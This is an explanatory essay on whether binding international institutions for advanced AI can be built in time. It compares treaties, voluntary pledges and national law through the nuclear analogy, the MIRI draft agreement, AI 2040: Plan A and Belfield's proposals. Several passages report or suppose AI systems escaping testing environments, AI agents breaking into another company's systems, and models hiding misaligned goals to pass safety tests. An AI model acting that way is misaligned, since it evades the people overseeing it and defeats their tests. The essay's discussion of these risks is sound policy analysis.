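# Whether binding international institutions for advanced AI can be built in time, and what the nuclear analogy shows

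## Voluntary pledges, treaties and the comparison with the bomb

International governance of AI means the rules, promises and organisations countries use to try to manage the technology together. Much of the current argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. A small number of companies build these models, chiefly in the United States and China. Some governments, lawyers and researchers want a treaty that limits what companies and states may do with them, with inspectors to check compliance. Others would rely on company promises or national law, or would prepare now and adopt binding limits later. Nearly everyone in the dispute cites the control of nuclear weapons as a precedent.

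Superintelligence means AI much more capable than the best people at almost every mental task. The US government has made the term less clear. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" but left the legal definitions unchanged, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* Some agencies still write "AI", according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, and AI developers mostly use "superintelligence" in its older sense of a still hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Proposals for treaties on superintelligence also use the older sense.

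The reason to involve other countries is that dangerous AI capabilities create externalities, harms that fall on people who had no say in the decision, and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes these as global. One such danger is loss of control, which *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) defines as people no longer being able to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system that acts on its own. The report deals with an incident that summer, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that three conditions had come together outside a laboratory: a goal the developers did not intend, the capability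 to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel also attributed the breach to neglect of basic cybersecurity, and it does not predict a severe loss of control. It infers from this failure, which crossed from one company to another, that the next could cross a national border. The inference is modest, since the same networks connect companies and countries.

A second danger is misuse. A criminal or a hostile state can use a model from another country to attack computer systems or get help with a weapon, so one country's lax rules put others at risk. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio says that science cannot yet rule out a catastrophe caused by malicious users or by AI acting by itself. A third danger is a race between states, in which each government drops tests or restraints it would otherwise keep because it fears that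 a rival will get ahead. A race makes the other two dangers worse, and it is the one a single country can do least to fix through its own laws.

### What makes an agreement binding

An agreement is binding when the states that join it have a duty to one another under international law to carry it out. It is usually a treaty, though it may be called a convention, protocol or pact. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires the company or government to keep. Breaking one may damage its maker's reputation or drive away customers.

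A treaty comes into being in stages, often years apart. Delegates negotiate and adopt a text, which states then sign. For most major treaties, signing signals that a state intends to join and obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state is obliged to carry out the terms only if it ratifies the treaty, the national step by which it accepts what it has signed, often after a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force once the number of states specified in its text have ratified it, and it binds only those that have.

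The one treaty devoted to AI in general is still not in force more than two years after it was first signed, which shows how long the gap between signing and entry into force can be. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. It calls the convention the "first-ever international legally binding treaty" of its kind. Ten parties signed that day, including the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to LexBlog, the convention needs ratification by five signatories, at least three of them Council of Europe members, and then takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. The Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists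 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. China is not on the list. Four more ratifications are needed, and at least three must come from member states because the EU is not itself a member of the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) has no entries on AI for November.

When a treaty enters into force, its parties become legally bound by it. Verification is how they find out whether the others are complying, and enforcement is how they stop or punish a party that is not. A treaty can be binding without inspectors or penalties, although people often confuse legal obligation with verification and enforcement. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, forbids its parties to develop or hold biological weapons, but it has only a small support unit and no inspectorate.

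A voluntary scheme can include more checking than that. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of large AI companies signed an accord on safety controls for frontier models. It provides for independent audits and for protections against unintended access to systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026) notes that the companies also promised internal monitoring and board oversight, but that the accord creates no legally binding rules. The headline of Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls it "morally binding". An auditor can find that a company broke its promise, but that finding does not by itself give a court or another government grounds to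 act.

### Seven kinds of institution

Proposals for an international AI body vary so much that two people who support "an international institution" may want very different things. The most useful overview is *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation. It sorts 49 proposals into seven models by function. The table gives one existing body and one proposed AI counterpart for each model.

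| Function | Existing body | Proposed AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Commission on Frontier AI, to establish a scientific position on risks and opportunities |
| Building political consensus and setting norms | G20 group of large economies | A forum that agrees informal standards, in a neutral host country |
| Coordinating policy and regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization | A body that certifies countries' oversight of AI, with trade barriers against those that fail |
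| Enforcing standards or restrictions | International Atomic Energy Agency | An inspectorate for superintelligence |
| Keeping stability and responding to emergencies | Financial Stability Board | Geotechnology Stability Board |
| Joint research | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | A consortium with a monopoly on the most advanced AI |
| Sharing benefits and access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Frontier AI Collaborative, to acquire or develop AI systems with pooled funds |

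These models place very different demands on a state. A scientific panel needs experts and a budget, and governments can ignore its reports. An enforcement body may need to inspect data centres that a government regards as vital to its security. The models also overlap in practice. The International Atomic Energy Agency is the standard example of enforcement, but the review also cites it as a regulator and, because it runs a reserve of nuclear fuel, as a distributor of benefits.

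The review lists three alternatives to creating a new organisation: regulating at home and letting the effects spread abroad through trade, applying existing international law to AI, and adapting bodies that already exist. States can also conclude a treaty without creating an organisation, and count on each party to comply so long as the others do. The review concentrates on new institutions, but cautions that people who draw analogies with bodies set up decades ago may underestimate how much has changed. It notes that the United States, for one, has been moving from treaties towards nonbinding agreements.

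### The nuclear model

Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. Under these checks, called safeguards, states declare their nuclear material and the agency tests the declarations through accounting, monitoring equipment and inspections. Most of the legal duty to accept safeguards comes from a separate agreement, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Under the NPT, the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to place their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. In exchange, they gain access to peaceful nuclear technology, and every party, including the five nuclear-weapon states, commits to pursuing disarmament negotiations.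 The agency depends largely on others for enforcement. Its board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where each of the five holds a veto.

Researchers had suggested nuclear-style agencies for AI for years before the idea reached politics in 2023. That May, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and two colleagues wrote that superintelligence would eventually need something like an IAEA, with the power to "inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards" and restrict how widely companies deploy a system. In June the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported an AI agency on the same model. Other fields also served as models. Ho (2023), in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, a post for Google DeepMind, observed that many discussions drew on existing bodies and listed civil aviation first among the examples.

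"The nuclear analogy" covers at least three different ideas, and an objection to one may not apply to the others. Some people want inspectors like the IAEA's. Others have the NPT's bargain in mind. *International AI Institutions* describes a proposal by Stafford and Trager in which the country that leads in AI shares the technology with countries far behind, which give up the race in return. The most ambitious model is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal, never adopted, for an international authority with a monopoly over dangerous nuclear activities. The closest AI proposal is Miotti's Multilateral AGI (artificial general intelligence) Consortium, which would combine a single secure facility for the most advanced work with a worldwide moratorium on systems above a set threshold of computing power. Dewey, who suggested a similar monopoly, conceded that it might be politically impossible.

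### What exists on paper

None of the instruments now in place comes close to any of these. The Council of Europe convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how capable a model may be. It is also loose on frontier AI, because private companies build most of it and each party can choose how to cover them. A party may apply the convention's obligations to companies directly, as Norway has declared it will, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine has chosen. In Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights*, Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, judged the treaty not especially binding because of this opt-in and an exemption for national security.

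The EU's AI Act has more force but a narrower reach. As legislation, it binds companies that offer AI in the EU wherever they are headquartered, but it places no duty on the American or Chinese government. Its rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, which made Brussels the world's top AI regulator, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). But a legislature can amend its own binding law, and the EU has delayed other parts of the Act. Duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring were also due on 2 August 2026, but an amending law moved them to December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products now start in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which lists both delays.

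The United Nations has an advisory panel and a forum on AI, neither with the power to bind governments. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The panel may assess risks but not prescribe policy, and its remit excludes military uses. Its *Preliminary Report* (July 2026) warns above all that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities, and adds that governments which wait for clear proof may miss their chance to act. The panel reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss the subject. The first Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. Its co-chairs reported that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the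 Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The second meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Before a UN review in September 2027, the new co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities, which falls far short of negotiating a treaty.

### The question and the main answers

These instruments fall far short of an IAEA for AI, and it is unclear whether states can close the gap before AI becomes so capable that limits would come too late. Some people want binding institutions now. They argue that competition will gradually weaken any promise a company or government is free to drop, and that treaties take so long that talks must start before the danger is clear. They cite the NPT as proof that bitter rivals can accept common rules and inspections.

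Supporters of voluntary commitments and national law answer that these can begin at once and change as the technology does, whereas a treaty could lock in today's guesses or restrain only the countries that mean to obey it. A third group accepts that binding limits may become necessary but thinks the means of checking them are not ready. It would first work on verification technology, shared science and contacts between governments, so that a treaty is possible when the politics allow. Both groups draw less hope from the nuclear record than treaty supporters do, because the NPT entered into force 25 years after the first bombs and several countries built weapons in the meantime. Treaty supporters can cite the same delay as a reason to start early. Which reading is right for AI depends largely on how much time there is and whether anyone could detect a hidden violation, and the nuclear precedent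 may be a poor guide to both.

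## The case for binding institutions now

The case for binding rules now starts from the fact that everyone would share the harm if advanced AI went badly wrong. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that anyone who built a superintelligence would threaten everyone else. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned for years that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. They argue that even a 10% chance of that outcome would be intolerable, since governments already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, for example in the nuclear industry. The 10% figure is based on opinion rather than measurement. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10%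 chance of an "extremely bad" outcome once AI outperforms people at every task, while most gave a lower chance.

Many people who build frontier AI share the worry and carry on anyway. Scher and colleagues describe them as stuck in a collective action problem, in which each acts in its own interest and all end up worse off. Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, has indicated that he takes part because others would build superintelligence without him. A company that stops loses customers and influence, and the danger remains because its competitors continue. A government that restrains its own companies faces the same problem with other governments.

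A two-player game makes the reasoning easier to check. Countries A and B each decide whether to hold back on frontier AI or race. The numbers are invented, higher is better, and each cell lists A's result first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A does better by racing either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when both could have had 3 by holding back. Exchanging promises doesn't change these numbers. A country that keeps its promise while the other races gets 0, the worst result in the table.

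Inspections can change the outcome. Let p be the chance that inspectors catch cheating early enough for the other country to start racing too, which leaves both with a payoff of 1. The average payoff from cheating is then 4 × (1 − p) + 1 × p, or 4 − 3p. Keeping the agreement yields 3, so it is the better choice whenever p is more than one third. Imperfect inspections can be enough, but how good they must be depends on the value of winning the race alone. If that were worth 10 instead of 4, cheating would yield 10 − 9p on average, and p would have to be more than 7/9, or about 78%. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance should therefore demand far better inspections than one that expects a modest advantage.

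Racing alone might also be worth less than it looks, perhaps only 2, if the winner would probably lose control of what it had built. Each country would then prefer to hold back as long as the other did, and would race only from fear of falling behind. Inspections would serve mainly to calm that fear. Scher and colleagues hold roughly this view, and they expect the political will for a deal to appear once leaders understand the danger.

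It is less clear how badly restraint by one country alone would fail. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before the next competitor caught up. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is more hopeful about one country going first. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he favours regulating AI in the US and then inviting China to match it. On this view, Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American progress also slows China's. If that is right, the 0 in the table is too low for the leading country, at least for a while, and a national law could be a first step towards a treaty.

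### The arguments from law and from past treaties

Lawyers and former officials publicly argued for binding institutions in September 2026, after a run of alarming news. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that models had broken out of their testing environments. On 8 September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic, warning that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Six days later the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient", as reported in Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

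In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that technology leaders' own warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Hongju Koh is a former legal adviser to the US State Department. A government can more easily dismiss warnings from a campaigner than from an executive who profits from the product. But an executive may still be wrong, or may want rules that burden smaller rivals, so the warnings are better evidence that the question is urgent than that any particular treaty is the answer.

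A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, argues for a dedicated international body, citing the IAEA as the precedent. It argues that national rules and company commitments leave a gap that no single state or industry group can close. Existing organisations such as the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, can only make recommendations. The post proposes putting standing committees of AI safety specialists inside a binding legal framework, which would give their findings a legal weight that the reports of the UN's scientific panel lack.

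Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue instead from history in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*. They point out that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and conclude that governments must now do the same for AI. Ahmet Üzümcü used to head the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors check compliance with a worldwide ban. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, had already said after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul that AI safety "cannot be left to voluntary agreements" and needs binding rules agreed worldwide, in a statement from The Elders, a group of former leaders.

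Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* adds more precedents, citing the protection of the ozone layer and two recent agreements, on cybercrime and ocean conservation. States with very different world views signed them because they saw a shared threat or a shared interest. This is good evidence that rivals can still conclude treaties, but weaker evidence that they will accept inspectors, which a limit on frontier AI would probably need. Governments know how to write agreements with independent verification, but they have had little recent practice. Uppsala University (2026) counted 17 new ones in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two was New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals and expired in February 2026 without a successor.

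Supporters also disagree with more sceptical observers about what would make governments act. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, says that governments should prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction can no longer be ignored. Both may be right, since Miotti is describing what governments should do and Chatham House what they are likely to do. If so, drafting a treaty today is useful because leaders will have a text ready when a crisis comes, which is one of the reasons Scher and colleagues give for writing theirs.

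### A ban, a slower pace or a licence

Supporters of binding rules disagree about what the rules should do. Miotti wants to prohibit superintelligence, and the MIRI researchers want to prohibit it until developers can build it safely. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Kokotajlo heads, wants to slow its arrival and keep the work in the open. A third approach is to license frontier AI, so that a company may proceed with a model once the model passes the required tests.

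Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has moved towards licensing. According to the Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, Anthropic argued mainly for transparency for several years, and in 2025 it supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei now says that transparency is no longer enough. He prefers to compare frontier models to aircraft, and says independent examiners should test them before release and ground any that fail.

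Licensing is enough only if examiners can recognise a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that they can, because nobody, including a regulator or an international standards body, knows how to achieve alignment, which means making an advanced AI system's goals match human values. They also want limits to apply before training, because once a dangerous model exists, governments must control everyone who can run it. Kokotajlo adds that a capable model might realise that its goals differ from its developers' and hide this for as long as that was useful, so tests could make a dangerous model look safe. If tests improve enough to rule this out, the case for a ban becomes much weaker and licensing looks like the less burdensome policy.

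A ban has its own weakness, since it has to last until the alignment problem is solved. Whether people prefer stopping or slowing down depends mostly on how long they think an agreement between the United States and China could last.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 would stop AI from becoming more capable while leaving existing systems in use. The United States and China would govern it through an Executive Council, and a technical body would coordinate the limits and the checks. The council could admit other powers later. Scher and colleagues keep it small so that fewer governments would have to consent to a rule change. They expect nearly all other states to join the agreement, some for security and access to AI infrastructure and others under pressure from sanctions.

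The draft's central rule limits the size of training runs, in which developers use large numbers of specialised chips to produce a model. It measures size in FLOP, single arithmetic operations by a computer. Runs above 10^24 FLOP, or a trillion trillion operations, would be illegal. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which the authorities would monitor. Smaller runs would need no permission. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are, so any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would reach well beyond the technology giants.

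The proposed ceiling is lower than the amount of computation used to train some models already on the market. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times the ceiling. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the ceiling. People could keep using these models, but no company could train another on that scale. Those proposing the ceiling say that nobody knows what size of training run would produce a dangerous model, and that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

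A limit on computing power would not hold for long by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need permission. A single invention can speed this up, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did by bringing about two years' worth of these savings at once.

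The draft would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or would defeat the checks, with exemptions for specific applications such as self-driving cars. The authors think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work, few enough for interviews and whistleblower programmes to be useful. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". This may well be the hardest provision to accept for a government that would agree to a limit on data centres, but anyone who wants to drop it has to explain what would happen in year five without it.

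Scher and colleagues admit to several other drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would lose money. Inspections could leak secrets. An authoritarian government could abuse the powers to track researchers and centralise computing. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse on this last point, because a private company will probably build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This reply should persuade only readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Others would be accepting definite surveillance to prevent a speculative concentration of power.

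Another weakness is that the draft lets existing chips continue running, a concession to those who want to keep using today's AI. A country that abandoned the agreement would therefore have those chips available at once. If the parties instead dismantled the chips and their supply chain, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning time and rely on strong checks and a willingness to act on them.

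The most obvious objection is that no government is about to sign. The authors acknowledge that "there is not yet political will to implement this agreement." They judged that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They propose adopting the agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures and ending with the full set of limits. Arms control has often developed this way. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* carries a similar text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose authors say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

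Staged adoption makes the plan more realistic but slower to take effect, and the proposal says time is short. It judged that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it at the time of writing. If training efficiency triples each year, a training run at the legal limit in late 2026 would produce a model roughly as capable as one trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP in late 2025, which is not far short of DeepSeek-R1's total. For every year of delay, negotiators would have to lower the limit or accept more capable models under it.

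### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is instead a recommendation, written as a year-by-year story in which the United States makes good decisions and other countries follow their interests. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it simply assumes the government does what the authors recommend. In the story, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

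The agreement mainly concerns chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an account by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and locate the existing ones. They would then move the chips to data centres that each side can audit. The authors estimate that 98.5% of existing chips could be found. There would be no single global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others could verify what those companies were doing. The remaining countries would have little say over the rules, but would receive data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth in return for joining.

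The deal comes in the late 2020s, and Semafor describes its immediate aim as a temporary pause in frontier research. In the early 2030s companies train larger models again, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause again, holding the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts. They set enormous numbers of these systems to work on alignment, inside data centres built to stop them from escaping. Around 2040, if people are confident that the systems are aligned, they hand the systems ultimate control of matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows. If nobody has solved alignment by then, the pause can continue indefinitely.

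Throughout Kokotajlo's plan, companies would have to publish how they do their research, including their model architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of his interview. Data centres that serve customers would stay private, and companies would keep their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that outside groups could then "check the AI company's homework". Openness would also show what values a company was training into its systems and let other companies and countries catch up, which would prevent a monopoly. The subtitle of Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* summarises the appeal: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that".

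Publishing the research could also spread the danger. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that researchers might publish a method so efficient that superhuman AI would need only modest hardware, making limits on giant data centres useless. The MIRI researchers' design restricts research for this reason. One of the plan's authors replied that restrictions on speech would damage public understanding of AI's risks, but was open to a stricter version if the political will appeared. The scenario also holds back progress in algorithms and relies mainly on added computing power, which inspectors can see. Another participant pointed out that secrecy has a problem too, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient method, each could use it without the other finding out. Neither side had a full answer, and an efficient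 enough algorithm would probably defeat both designs.

The AI Futures Project expects the deal to collapse eventually, so it does not ask for a longer halt. Astral Codex Ten cites nuclear precedents. The START agreements between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Hidden chips are another reason to hurry, because if China concealed the 1.5% of chips that inspectors could not find, a secret project might gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. The plan is therefore to finish the alignment work before the treaty or the inspections fail.

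But the same plan allows the world's computing power to keep growing. Kokotajlo acknowledges that if the deal broke down, the parties could resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. The plan's remedy is to destroy the new data centres if the agreement fails. In the scenario, China builds its data centres in Canada and America builds its in Mongolia, where each would struggle to defend them from the other. This mutual destruction would be hard to rely on in a crisis, because each government would have strong reasons to save its own machines.

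Even the slow path is fast and dangerous. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work. Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe with the plan in place, which is higher than the 10% that Scher and colleagues consider intolerable. He compares it to "playing Russian roulette with everyone" but maintains that every alternative is worse. The preference for Plan A over a long ban is tentative. In the same online discussion, an author called a prolonged stop a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

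Some critics reject Plan A altogether because they do not expect superintelligence any time soon. The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, regards this as the strongest and loudest objection, and in some ways the best. If they are right, governments would be accepting inspections and delay to avoid something that was not about to happen. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, but someone who expects that to take decades has little reason to want Plan A now.

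Its authors do not claim that politicians are ready for it either. Axios lists a gridlocked Congress, tensions with China and an administration that had only just come round to AI safety as obstacles. Kokotajlo replied that it is still worth recommending the right course, even if the audience will probably not listen. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20%.

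### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed a less restrictive arrangement in September 2024, with no general ban or planned pause. An International AI Agency would set safety standards for the largest training runs, check that companies followed them, and help more countries gain access to the technology. This copies the IAEA's mix of promotion and inspection. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, which would play the role of the NPT, members would export advanced AI chips in large quantities only to countries that met the agency's standards.

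A country that wanted frontier AI would thus have a practical reason to accept inspection. It could not easily avoid inspection by stockpiling chips, because new generations overtake old ones within a few years. Many steps in making AI chips also depend on one to three companies, whereas Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the items that nuclear exporters control. The rules would cover fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced.

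Belfield would build all this gradually. National AI safety institutes would test new models and share their methods, and governments would turn the results into common standards at international summits. Monitoring would begin with simple checks that companies had published what they promised, and trial inspections of data centres would come last. The process might take years or decades. The IAEA adopted its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, about thirteen years after its founding.

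China is the largest difficulty. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely begin with American allies and without China, given US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese objections to existing chip controls and fears of espionage. In the game above, such an agency restrains A and its allies but leaves B free to race, unless B is short of chips. Belfield answers that export controls already deny China advanced chips, and that the agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access. That offer would appeal less to China if it could make enough advanced chips itself. Belfield expected this to take years if not decades, but Astral Codex Ten's account of Plan A counts Huawei and SMIC among the few companies able to design or make AI chips.

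Belfield concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and research into methods that need fewer chips. It would also divide the world into countries that are allowed to have frontier AI and countries that are not, and the NPT has drawn a similar complaint. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent it.

The slow approach also depends on governments keeping their existing national rules. Belfield started from American requirements that companies notify the government of their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. Those requirements came from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, four months after Belfield wrote.

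## The case for voluntary rules, national law or preparing first

Opponents of a global treaty can see an advantage in how easily President Trump revoked those American requirements, though anyone who wants lasting limits on AI will see a weakness. A country can repeal a national rule that turns out to be wrong, whereas a party to a treaty has to persuade the other parties to amend it, or else withdraw. The freedom to repeal could be very useful if nobody yet knows which rules are right.

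### The price of delay

A treaty that held AI back could lead to deaths by delaying medical cures, although nobody could identify the victims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI down but also believes that it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He writes that his father died of a disease only a few years before a cure arrived.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, for a rough calculation, that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths once it arrived. Each year of delay would then mean 6 million more deaths, equal to about 0.07% of the people now alive. Counting only those people, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. Delay will therefore seem worthwhile to someone who puts that chance at 10% and thinks a year of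 safety work would reduce it noticeably, but not to someone who thinks the danger is imaginary or that a treaty would do nothing about it.

David Sacks is much closer to the second position. He co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, and was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026. In an interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." He holds developers responsible for making their products safe.

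A second problem is fixing rules before anyone understands the risks. In August 2026 the evidence on whether AI was speeding up its own development was mixed, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Anthropic's tests put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, but Epoch AI, an independent research group, had measured no recent speed-up. Forecasts also differed. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expected AI to take over AI research completely by 2028, while a simple model from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, projected that AI would do over 99% of it by 2032. Diplomats drafting a treaty that month would have had little basis for choosing a limit.

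Treaty supporters can reply that the measurements will always disagree like this. By September Amodei was convinced that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, so a government that waited for the measurements to agree could easily have waited too long. Supporters would rather write a strict limit and give a council the power to change it, as the MIRI draft does. That answers part of the objection, but a council of rival governments may still find it hard to relax a rule when one of them benefits from keeping it.

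### Who would write the rules

When Amodei proposed American legislation in November 2026, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that audits and risk assessments are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can easily absorb. Sacks wrote that they don't work for "the long tail of small custom models proliferating in the enterprise". A $10 million audit would take 0.02% of revenue from a company with revenues of $50 billion, but it would bankrupt a startup with $5 million.

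Sacks was attacking a national law, but his charge would be more serious against a treaty. A startup can lobby Congress to repeal a bad law, but it has far less influence over an international council, where large companies can afford permanent representatives and governments may want to protect their national champions.

People who favour regulation share some of this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but would not let Anthropic and OpenAI design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slower race while Anthropic was winning it. Both want someone other than the AI companies to write the rules, so their objection applies to company influence over a treaty but hardly to the treaty itself. The MIRI researchers, for instance, sell no AI, and their draft treaty exempts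 small training runs completely.

A treaty that exempts small developers avoids most of the charge of regulatory capture, but it leaves a safety gap. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, because anyone can download one and customise it until few safeguards remain. Extending the treaty to small developers would close that gap but make Sacks's argument much stronger.

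After Amodei's September essay, Sacks told the companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He opposed suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and rejected an approval process that would replace product liability. Under product liability, people harmed by a product can sue its maker, so a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and no regulator has to predict which risks matter. From 9 December 2026, the EU treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, which means a victim need not prove that the maker was careless. However, the EU applies this rule alongside the AI Act, so it is a weak precedent for relying on liability alone.

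Liability works best for harms that are small enough to pay for. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could become able to take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Few companies could pay such a bill, and a company that cannot pay has less reason to fear liability. Victims in other countries might also struggle to sue. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei would keep liability and add regulation. If a disaster could cost more than any company can pay, those who rely on the courts would have to concede that somebody must act before the harm occurs.

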